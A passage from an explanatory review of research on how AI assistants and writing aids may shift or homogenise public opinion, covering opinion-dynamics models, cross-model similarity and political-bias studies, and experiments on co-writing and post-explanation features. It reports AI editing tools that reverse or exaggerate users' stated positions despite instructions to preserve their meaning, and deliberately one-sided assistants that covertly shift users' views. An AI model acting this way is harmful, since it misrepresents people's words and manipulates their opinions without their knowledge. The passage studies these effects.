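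They also recommend a ratio of non-users to partial users to full users of about 4:12:1 for the greatest diversity. That mix produced the most separate clusters when ε was 0. At that setting, non-users and partial users listen to nobody with a different opinion, so there is no difference between them, and the ratio is of little use as advice.

*Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics* (Pineda and Buendía, 2014) describes a model in which people sometimes meet one another and sometimes meet a media source whose opinion is fixed at 1. The source influences only people whose opinions are within their own confidence bound, ε, of its opinion. If people meet only the source, it wins over only those who started within that distance, but if they also meet one another, its followers can bring in people who started further away. For some values of ε, a source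 that people met too often became less likely to win a majority, because its first followers moved away from everyone else's opinions before they could influence them. An assistant with an unpopular opinion might likewise gain more followers if people consulted it less.

Repulsion between people can also help such a source influence them. In *Mass media and repulsive interactions in continuous-opinion dynamics* (2010), Vaz Martins, Pineda and Toral found that a population was most receptive to an outside message when the people in an intermediate share of pairs repelled each other.

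When there are two fixed sources, people's opinions need not settle between them. Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, placed two sources at equal distances on either side of neutral. In their model, people can be influenced by either source, however far it is from their own opinion, but they are more likely to choose the closer one. In the simulations, people always ended up in consensus or in two camps.

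The consensus can also be lopsided. If a group that agrees is slightly above neutral, its members choose the upper source a little more often, which moves them further up and makes them even more likely to choose it again. Zheng and Porter show that this happens when the sources are more than 0.2 from neutral on a scale from 0 to 1. With sources at 0.25 and 0.75, the group settles at about 0.32 or 0.68, depending on chance. Two equally strong assistants with opposite opinions could therefore shift the whole group to one side.

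### Listening to an assistant that disagrees

Most of these results depend on whether people listen to an assistant whose answer is far from their own opinion. If they all do, and nobody is stubborn, a single assistant leads to consensus even when people would never listen to one another across the same distance. If they don't, bounded confidence applies to the assistant as it does to any other source, and the assistant can leave existing camps unchanged or create new ones.

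People might be more willing to listen to an assistant than to a political opponent, since they chose to ask it. The experiments on human influence described earlier also found little sign of a sharp threshold beyond which people stop listening. But people in those experiments most often did not change their opinions at all, and how much an assistant changes them has to be measured separately.

It also matters whether the same people always ignore the assistant. If each person ignores it occasionally, the group still reaches consensus, but more slowly. Suppose D and E always ignore it while A, B and C always listen, again with ε = 0.22 and w = 0.1. A, B and C move towards the average until they are close enough to influence D and E, and all five meet at 0.67. If everyone had listened, they would have met at 0.44, much further from where D and E began. So if one political side trusts assistants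 less than the other, a shared assistant could produce agreement nearer to the distrustful side's original views than to the other side's.

Direct tests with people are only beginning. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks of people, networks of AI agents and mixed networks. In preliminary results, the mixed network ended with the lowest polarisation and the most agreement between neighbours. This is consistent with people listening to AI participants, but it does not show that they listened to the ones they disagreed with.

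## What assistants answer and who uses which

In the oracle model, everyone receives the same report, so their opinions converge. Real assistants resemble that oracle only if they give similar answers and people on different political sides consult the same assistants, or at least ones that agree. Researchers have measured in some detail how similar the answers are, but they know much less about who chooses which assistant.

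### How similar the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made the best-known claim that language models all sound alike. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar pairs of embeddings were, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave identical mottos when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth.

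Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which are low because such answers don't share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team collected answers from people, so it is unknown how much of that excess is peculiar to machines.

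Counting ideas shows how varied answers are more clearly than comparing embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and a sculptor, the next most common, in 18.4%. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so the models can produce other ideas but seldom do so by default. However, most of the requests studied in this debate were for creative writing, and models that repeat the same metaphor may not give equally uniform answers about tax policy.

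Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied claims about the world, which matter more for opinion. They put 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics to 27 systems, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Their measure of diversity is a relative of the effective number of opinions:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

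where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. A system that made 100 different claims equally often would have a D of 100.

The diversity of claims rose from one generation of models to the next in every family except Qwen. GPT-5, the most diverse system, scored 2,621, but the first 40 pages of Google results averaged 3,110, 19% more. Systems that retrieved web pages before answering made more varied claims than those that relied on their training, and small models made more varied claims than large ones. On topics tied to a particular country, the claims matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language one for five of the eight countries tested.

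Few people read 40 pages of search results, so an individual may well see more claims in a chatbot's answer than in the two links they would have opened. The comparison is more informative about a whole population, because its members open different links. It doesn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra claims on the web are presumably wrong.

### Positions on political issues

Before Sweden's September 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 107 policy proposals, most of them from questionnaires that Swedish voters use to find the party closest to them. The researchers combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay or a social media post, and asked each model for one text with no stated direction, one in favour and one against. Another language model rated the 148,302 responses on a five-point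 scale, converted here to the usual range from 0 to 1.

When the request stated no direction, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral differed from one another by about 0.05 on average. Their average distance was about 0.08 from Grok and 0.10 from GPT, the model behind ChatGPT. GPT and Grok were furthest apart, at 0.14. GPT stood out because balanced text was its most common response by a clear margin on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote one-sided text more often and ranked the proposals differently. Its positions had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other models, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for the rest.

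Small average differences conceal large ones on a few contested issues.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 0.98 | 0.70 |

Grok took the more conservative position on all three proposals. A habit of agreeing with proposals can't explain this, because agreeing with the second is liberal and agreeing with the third is conservative.

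That habit probably affected the results in general. No model wrote mostly against any proposal when the request didn't say which side to take. One request the researchers counted as neutral was for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which more or less invites support. The scores are therefore better evidence of differences between models than of each model's position.

All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically reliable amount. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a sign of moderation, but the result partly follows from how distance was calculated. The questionnaires gave parties no neutral option, so a model that wrote only balanced text would be between 0.25 and 0.5 from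 every party. The measured distances, 0.36 to 0.48, fall within that range. What counts as the middle also depends on the country. In an earlier American study with a similar design, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

Assistants can also share a bias that has little to do with left and right. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo wrote two versions of each climate policy dilemma, one with a measure already in force and the other with the same measure newly proposed. In one dilemma, the measure was pausing wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), six chatbots recommended the measure about 70% of the time when it was already in force and about 34% when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which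 chatbot answered. The researchers found no strong sign of the same bias in advice on recipes or home heating.

If this holds for other policies, assistants would lead people in the same country to agree more with its current laws and with each other, but would not narrow differences of opinion between countries with different laws. Their advice would also change once a law passed, so most assistants could advise against a reform in spring and support it by autumn, with no new evidence about whether it works.

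### The case that assistants restore expert influence

Several writers see this similarity as good news. In March 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams argued that social media had shifted influence from experts to the public, and that language models shift it back. He calls the models "a technocratising force" (quoted in Roper 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Human experts can do this too, but Williams thinks they often come across as condescending, whereas a chatbot will keep answering a sceptic's questions with the same patience.

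In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes technologies that make people's pictures of reality diverge from those that make them converge. The printing press caused divergence by letting readers compare texts and notice contradictions. American network television made people's pictures of reality more alike, since 90% of the sets in use at dinner time in the mid-1960s showed one of three evening newscasts. Matthews expects language models to work more like television, because they are trained on much the same text and respond to everyone alike until a user supplies some context.

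Matthews's main example is Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration agent shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, users on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered no, which annoyed many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. According to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, X users ask Grok thousands of times a day whether something is true.

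Kotran adds a commercial reason to expect reliable answers. Social media companies earn money from attention, while AI developers build first for lawyers, bankers and consultants, who need a model that gets facts right. That incentive is strongest for facts a client can check, and it gives developers less reason to care how their model handles political topics such as immigration.

In the *Financial Times* in March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch compared chatbots' answers on political topics with those of the American public, using data from the Cooperative Election Study, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew conversations towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right, but all of them drew conversations away from the extremes. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines, which are more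 common among people who post on social media than in the general population. Kotran describes the analysis as a simulation, so it is evidence of what chatbots say to people with different views, not of whether those people change their minds.

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, criticises the data because the survey questions were apparently chosen to bring out differences between Democratic and Republican voters, so that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the movement away from the extremes was away from ordinary party positions. The post also points out that the public remained divided after the chatbots' nudge, and concludes that the data show little homogenisation.

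That conclusion doesn't follow. In the oracle example, the five people were still in two camps after one step, yet they later reached consensus. The long-run result depends on whether later conversations have the same effect, which a simulation of one round can't show.

The thesis also depends on what people would otherwise have used. In an experiment by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), people researched political issues with either a chatbot or internet search. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by the same amount in both groups. Someone who replaces search with a chatbot may therefore be no better informed. The gain that Williams and Matthews hope for would have to come from people who replace a social media feed with a chatbot, which the experiment did not test.

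### When the experts are wrong

According to Hvylya, Williams accepts that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models might reduce the diversity of ideas in society. Television, to which Matthews compares them, had the same drawback. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the newsman Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. A few years later Smith's view was acceptable on air. The networks had brought Americans closer to a common view, but on segregation that view was worse than the one they kept out.

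A majority vote can become less accurate even when each voter becomes more accurate. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right, independently of the others. The majority is then almost certain to be right. If they all instead adopt the answer of an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each person is much more reliable, but the majority is wrong 10% of the time because everyone makes the assistant's mistakes.

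When the assistant is wrong, the remaining voters can still outvote its followers if those followers make up less than about a sixth of the electorate. This calculation overstates the damage an assistant can do, because real voters' errors were never fully independent: people shared newspapers and prejudices before chatbots existed. It is still a reason to measure how often assistants are wrong about the same things.

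Assistants' errors do mislead people. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines before and after checking them with a chatbot. The chatbot's verdicts changed people's trust significantly, including when they were wrong or inconclusive.

From Arse to Elbow also objects that a handful of companies control the main assistants, as press barons once controlled newspapers, so "moderate" could come to mean whatever suits them. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers behind the Swedish study, notes in the Chalmers statement that Musk has said Grok should be more in line with his own views, and she sees more of those views in its texts. Matthews draws the opposite lesson from Grok's answers about the Minneapolis shooting. Both can be right, because video and witnesses limit what a generally accurate model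 can say about a shooting, but a developer has much more freedom on questions that such evidence doesn't settle, such as whether teachers should report undocumented migrants.

### Do people choose assistants by politics?

The Pew survey found that Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost the same rate, but that doesn't show whether they use the same ones. The clearest evidence that they choose differently comes from X, where users can call on Grok or its rival Perplexity by mentioning it in a post. He and colleagues cite preliminary work by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, who found that Republicans tended to pick Grok. The same researchers found growing demand for chatbot fact-checks in both parties. X is unusual, though, because the two chatbots are equally easy to reach there and one belongs to the platform's owner. Most people probably use whatever chatbot their phone,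 employer or search engine offers.

Many users see no political reason to choose one assistant over another. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a British survey in which about a third of chatbot users had used one to research politics and current affairs before the 2024 election. Of those, 62% considered chatbots politically neutral, and the rest were evenly split over which way chatbots leaned. These views may change as more people hear about differences between models.

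People still seem to listen to an assistant whose politics differ from their own. He and colleagues built two versions of their fact-checker from the same model, GPT 5.1. One was instructed to reflect left-leaning views and drew on outlets such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones*. The other was instructed to reflect right-leaning views and drew on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both reduced trust in false headlines, whether or not participants saw the chatbot as politically close to them. The chatbot's politics mattered only when it confirmed a true headline that was politically distant from the participant. In that case, a politically distant chatbot raised trust less than a more moderate one did. This is some evidence against a sharp confidence threshold for assistants, at least on questions of fact.

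A reputation for bias can matter even when everyone uses the same product. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which Republicans read a warning that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats read one that it leaned right. It reports that perceived bias made the model less persuasive. In the oracle model, such warnings lower the AI weight w. If only one side hears them, the shared assistant mainly moves the other side, as in the earlier example where D and E ignored the oracle.

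How much sorting matters depends on how far apart the assistants are. Suppose there are two, and a larger share of one political side uses the second. The average answers that reach the two sides then differ by

(difference in the share using the second assistant) × (distance between the assistants)

If 60% of one side and 30% of the other use one assistant, and everyone else uses a rival whose answers differ from it by 0.14, the average answers the two sides receive differ by only 0.04. If the assistants differ by 0.31, as Grok and the other models do on reporting migrants, the averages differ by 0.09.

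Complete sorting can have very different effects on different issues. Suppose A, B and C start at 0.2 and use one assistant, while D and E start at 0.8 and use another. Everyone heeds their assistant at any distance, with w = 0.1 and ε = 0.22. If the assistants are 0.14 apart, at 0.43 and 0.57, the two camps come within ε of each other after 17 steps, and all five people end up close to 0.49. If the assistants are at 0.49 and 0.80, the camps settle at those positions and never influence each other. The same two products could therefore bring a sorted population together on most issues but keep it divided over migration.

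All this assumes that an assistant gives every user the same answer. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT adapted its answers to political views it had inferred from custom instructions and memory, and that its default answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users. Bruinsma and colleagues tested models with no user history, whereas regular users have built one up.

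### Tests and rules for political neutrality

AI companies have started to publish their own measurements of political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic's questions phrased in several ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its models stayed close to neutral on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. A month later Anthropic published a test that uses pairs of requests, such as arguments for each party's health policy, and counts a model as even-handed if it helps equally well with both. Using a Claude model as the grader, Anthropic scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%.

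Grok's high score on Anthropic's test is compatible with the Swedish results because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's measures whether a model will argue either side on request, while the main Swedish comparison measures what a model writes when the prompt doesn't name a side. The Swedish researchers also tested a later version of Grok than Anthropic did. When their prompts did name a side, all six models complied most of the time, writing in favour of a proposal in 83% to 93% of cases when asked to, and against it in 97% to 99%.

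The two kinds of neutrality have different effects on a population. An assistant that gives everyone the same balanced answer is a shared source. One that argues whichever side the user requests is also even-handed, but it gives each camp better arguments for what it already thinks. In Zu's data, requests for information far outnumbered requests for help with writing, which suggests that people use assistants in the first way more often.

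In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and ideologically neutral. The order explains neutrality partly by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favour. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a model with an openly declared lean could qualify. The order applies to government purchases and not to the assistants the public uses, though companies often sell both groups the same underlying model.

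Bruinsma and colleagues point out that neutrality has several meanings, some of them incompatible. An assistant can give both sides equal space, give each side space in proportion to its support, or follow the evidence. The third meaning conflicts with the other two when experts agree and the public doesn't. Williams's argument depends on this third meaning.

### If persuasion becomes cheap

So far the owners of assistants have had a political lean but no plan to shape public opinion. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) asks what distribution of opinion a political elite would choose if AI made persuasion cheap. In the model, a share p of the public supports a policy, and the elite can enact what it wants only with majority support. The elite's own preference may change between periods as circumstances change. Moving support from p to p′ has a cost, which Kunievsky's simulations set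 at k(p′ − p)², so large shifts are disproportionately expensive.

A single elite never moves support away from an even split:

|p′ − ½| ≤ |p − ½|

An elite whose preference may change benefits from an evenly divided public, because it can then tip the majority either way at little cost. Suppose there are two periods, getting its way is worth 1 to the elite in each, and in the second it is equally likely to agree or disagree with the current majority. If the cost of shifting opinion is k = 10, the elite leaves a 90% majority alone because reducing it would cost too much. If the cost halves to k = 5, the elite does best by reducing support to about 77%, even though it currently agrees with the majority.

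Competition can reverse this. When two elites with opposed aims alternate in power, the one in office may prefer a majority too large for its rival to overturn. The rival won't spend more on persuasion than the policy is worth to it, so a majority is safe in the last period if it is at least √(1/k) above one half, which is 82% support when k = 10 and 95% when k = 5. Below k = 4, even unanimous support is not safe. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, cheap persuasion also led two competing elites back towards an even split.

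Kunievsky calls an even split polarisation, but opinions in the model are only yes or no, so a split doesn't show how strongly people disagree. Kunievsky also assumes that money buys support and that the public never becomes suspicious. The experiment with bias warnings suggests that people discount an assistant once they believe it is working against their side, so an owner with such a plan would need to hide it. Regular outside testing would make hiding it harder. Chara Podimata of MIT, who co-wrote a study of 16 million chatbot responses about an election, told Fortune (2025) that such research should become "a staple of every election" in the United States.

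## AI that rewrites and explains what people say to each other

People use AI to polish their posts, finish their sentences, and explain what someone else meant. Even if they aren't asking for an opinion, the text that reaches a reader can express a slightly different position from its author's. If one system edits or explains millions of messages in the same way, these small changes could add up.

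### What changes when a model improves a post

LinkedIn offered users an AI tool for improving their posts for more than two years before withdrawing it. Tsirtsis and colleagues imitated such a tool with nine language models, eight of them open models that are small by current standards. They used human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. In one task the models turned an argument into a post, and in the other they improved an existing Twitter post. The researchers instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

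The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by combining five classifiers, which compared it with texts that people had already labelled. The combined score matched the human label for 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments. The bias of an edit is the text's score after the edit minus its score before.

The models shifted the stance on most topics, largely in the same direction. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, made Twitter posts more favourable to feminism, legal abortion and action on climate change, and less favourable to atheism. It also made them more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the bias may be a tendency towards positive wording rather than a political leaning.

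These results leave out the largest changes, which are edits that reversed the author's position. Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded these edits from their main analysis because they assumed that people would not publish posts that contradicted their own views. The table gives the share of posts that two of the models reversed.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to for | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against |
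|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 1.6% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some reversals were misreadings. One model rewrote a sarcastic post about melting ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, as a sincere warning. Most users would probably catch that. The classifiers also make mistakes and might score a post as more favourable only because the edit removed an insult. GPT-5.6 Luna, the one proprietary model, reversed fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, so better models may preserve meaning better. But it still reversed a fifth of the arguments against gun control.

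A model's stated opinions predict these edits poorly, with a correlation of only 0.41 across models and topics. When asked directly, for example, the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism, but they tended to edit posts against it. A test like the Swedish one in the previous section therefore can't replace a test of how a model edits.

### How small edits add up

Tsirtsis and colleagues added the edits to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which each person keeps a weight s on their original opinion. Other people no longer receive a person's opinion x but an edited version of it:

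y = m x + (1 − m) ν

Here ν is the AI's neutral point, the one position it leaves unchanged, and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the author's own position keeps. The full rule is

xᵢ(t+1) = s xᵢ(0) + (1 − s) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ [m xⱼ(t) + (1 − m) ν]

The five people in the running example have an average opinion of 0.44. If m = 0.8 and ν = 0.8, editing everyone's opinion once raises the average by 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, which is the one-off bias. If s = 0.3 and everyone gives everyone equal weight, 70% of that bias reaches people's opinions in the first step, raising the average by 0.050. People then write from these higher opinions, the AI edits what they write, and the second step adds 0.028. Each step adds 56% (0.7 × 0.8) as much as the one before, so the total rise is 0.115 and the average settles at 0.55.

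Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general result for people who are equally stubborn and whose influence is balanced, meaning that the weights other people and they themselves put on each person's opinion also add up to 1:

long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

In the example the factor is 0.7/0.44, or 1.59. But conversation doesn't always amplify the bias. With s = 0.5 the factor is 0.83, and for people at least that stubborn it is below 1 for any m.

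The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, using edits measured from Gemma instead of the straight-line formula. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Opinion shifted most when users were not very stubborn and the AI favoured the slightly smaller of two almost equal sides.

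A high factor, such as 8.9, can occur even when the shift is very small. The next table applies the formula to the five people with s = 0.1 and ν = 0.8.

| m | One-off bias | Factor | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 8.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.072 | 3.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.180 | 1.6 | 0.29 |

The weakest edit has the highest factor and the smallest effect. In the simulations, the factor can also be high because its denominator, the one-off bias, depends on how the AI edits people's original opinions. Conversation makes those opinions more moderate, and the AI may edit moderate opinions more heavily. If the edits to the original opinions nearly cancel out, the denominator is tiny. Tsirtsis and colleagues plot the absolute shifts as well as the ratios, and anyone who quotes the 8.9 should also give the absolute shift.

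### What editing does to the spread

The formula covers only the average. The effect on the spread depends on who reads whom. If all five people read one another equally, they all receive the same edited average and differ only because they are stubborn. With s = 0.3, m = 0.8 and ν = 0.8, they end at 0.42, 0.48, 0.54, 0.63 and 0.69. The AI raises each person's final opinion by 0.115 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged at 0.10.

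A shared editor can bring the opinions of people who never read one another closer together. Suppose that A, B and C start at 0.2, D and E start at 0.8, and each camp reads only its own posts. Without the AI, nobody's opinion changes. With it, A, B and C rise to 0.39 while D and E stay at 0.8, so the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.41. The gap ends at 68% of its original size wherever the neutral point lies. The formula is the same as for stubborn users of a shared oracle, with 1 − m in place of w.

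This requires edits that pull every post towards the same point. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can also push positions towards the extremes. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals and then received an AI version from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which they could edit. Readers who knew nothing about the AI judged writers who had its help to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, than the same writers without it.

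The same readers also saw the AI-assisted writers as more alike on 22 of 29 measures. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points, mainly because the AI raised perceived confidence most among writers who had sounded unsure. AI assistance can therefore make writers sound more alike while making their positions appear more extreme.

The AI exaggerates when m is above 1. The proof by Tsirtsis and colleagues excludes this case, but the same algebra works if m(1 − s) is below 1 and the posts stay on the scale. Suppose two camps at 0.4 and 0.6 read only their own side, with s = 0.3, ν = 0.5 and m = 1.1. They end at 0.37 and 0.63, so exaggerating by 10% widens the gap by 30%. If the camps are the same size and everyone reads everyone equally, the exaggerations cancel and the AI has no effect.

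Writers edited the AI's text only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, even though most had said that they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In follow-up experiments, Röttger and colleagues warned writers about this effect, but the warning changed neither how often they edited the text nor how often they preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't help either. The researchers then had the model produce several drafts and used two other models, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the draft closest to the writer's own stance. That cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph less often (49% of cases, down from 59%), so a company that wants people to use its writing aid has little reason to make that change.

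Readers did not seem to discount the exaggeration. In another follow-up, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further than the human ones did. The difference came from paragraphs in which the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and was not detectable where the AI had changed that impression only a little.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, the AI changes the message but not the writer's opinion. Experiments on co-writing suggest that AI can change both.

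In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. These participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for that side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant moved attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations towards the side it argued for.

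Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistant also influenced the posts of people who took their time. Only 10% of those who agreed with the one-sided assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In one of them, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who received suggestions in favour of it ended almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than the control group on a five-point scale, or about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who only read a list of the AI's arguments before writing moved less, so the arguments alone don't account for the effect.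 About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their attitudes shifted too.

The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not change. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. About three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

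All these assistants were deliberately one-sided, so the experiments are evidence of what a biased assistant could do. An ordinary one may have much less influence. The experiments also measured only short-term effects, and how long a change lasts is decisive in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. A single change to someone's current opinion fades because people keep returning to their original one, but a change to the original opinion has a permanent effect. If co-writing permanently raised the original opinions of all five people by 0.05, their average would end 0.034 higher, on top of the 0.115 from edited messages.

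### Explaining other people's posts

AI systems can also explain messages to the people reading them. In X's "Explain this post" feature, Grok adds context to other people's posts. Readers can still see the original, so an explanation probably changes how they understand a post less than a rewrite would.

X publishes the instructions behind this feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce it. They gave Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and collected five explanations of each. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170, and another language model judged which side each claim supported. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% for pro-life posts. The researchers estimate that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with a plausible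 range from 9 to 38.

They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. One was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions.) Without that guideline, there was no longer a statistically significant bias towards either side. Including it raised the difference in support by an estimated 20 points. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so a company could shift how its AI explains a topic without intending to.

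The sample has only 78 posts, all from around 2016 and all on one issue, and collecting many claims about each post doesn't make up for that. The pro-life posts may also have been easier to support with facts than the pro-choice ones. This possibility weakens the evidence for a general slant more than the evidence about the guideline, because the researchers tested the same posts with and without the guideline.

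The audit did not measure whether explanations influence readers, but a related experiment did. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw search results with AI summaries that stressed either the benefits or the harms of a publicly debated topic. Their attitudes, intentions and policy support were closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle.

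Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European Union law would prevent this kind of influence. The AI Act has strict rules for systems intended to influence votes, but a writing aid or an explainer has another purpose. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to deal with systemic risks, but it is unclear whether a court would count a slanted edit as one if it is neither illegal nor false.

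### Mediators that look for common ground

Some researchers build AI intermediaries to improve political discussion. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested messages to one person in a divisive online conversation, who could accept, change or ignore them. The other person then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but their policy positions did not change.

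Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere built an AI system to help people agree. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and rational discussion leads people to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

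Each member first privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election to pick the leading drafts, which the members then rank themselves. They privately criticise the winning draft, and the system produces revised statements for a final vote.

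In a comparison with human mediators, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator. In groups where the human's statement won, opinions seemed to converge in much the same way. The machine's clearer advantage is speed, since it takes seconds rather than the minutes people need.

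Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. This difference rose by about eight percentage points on average. If three people in a group of five agree and two disagree, the difference is 20 points, and if one of the two changes sides, it becomes 60. One such change in every five groups would therefore produce an average rise of eight points. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. The measure excludes differences between people on the same side, so it doesn't show how much the spread of opinions fell.

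The measure did not change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions, with no mediator. This matters for bounded confidence because the mediated groups converged after reading a joint statement, although seeing each other's views had not been enough to produce convergence.

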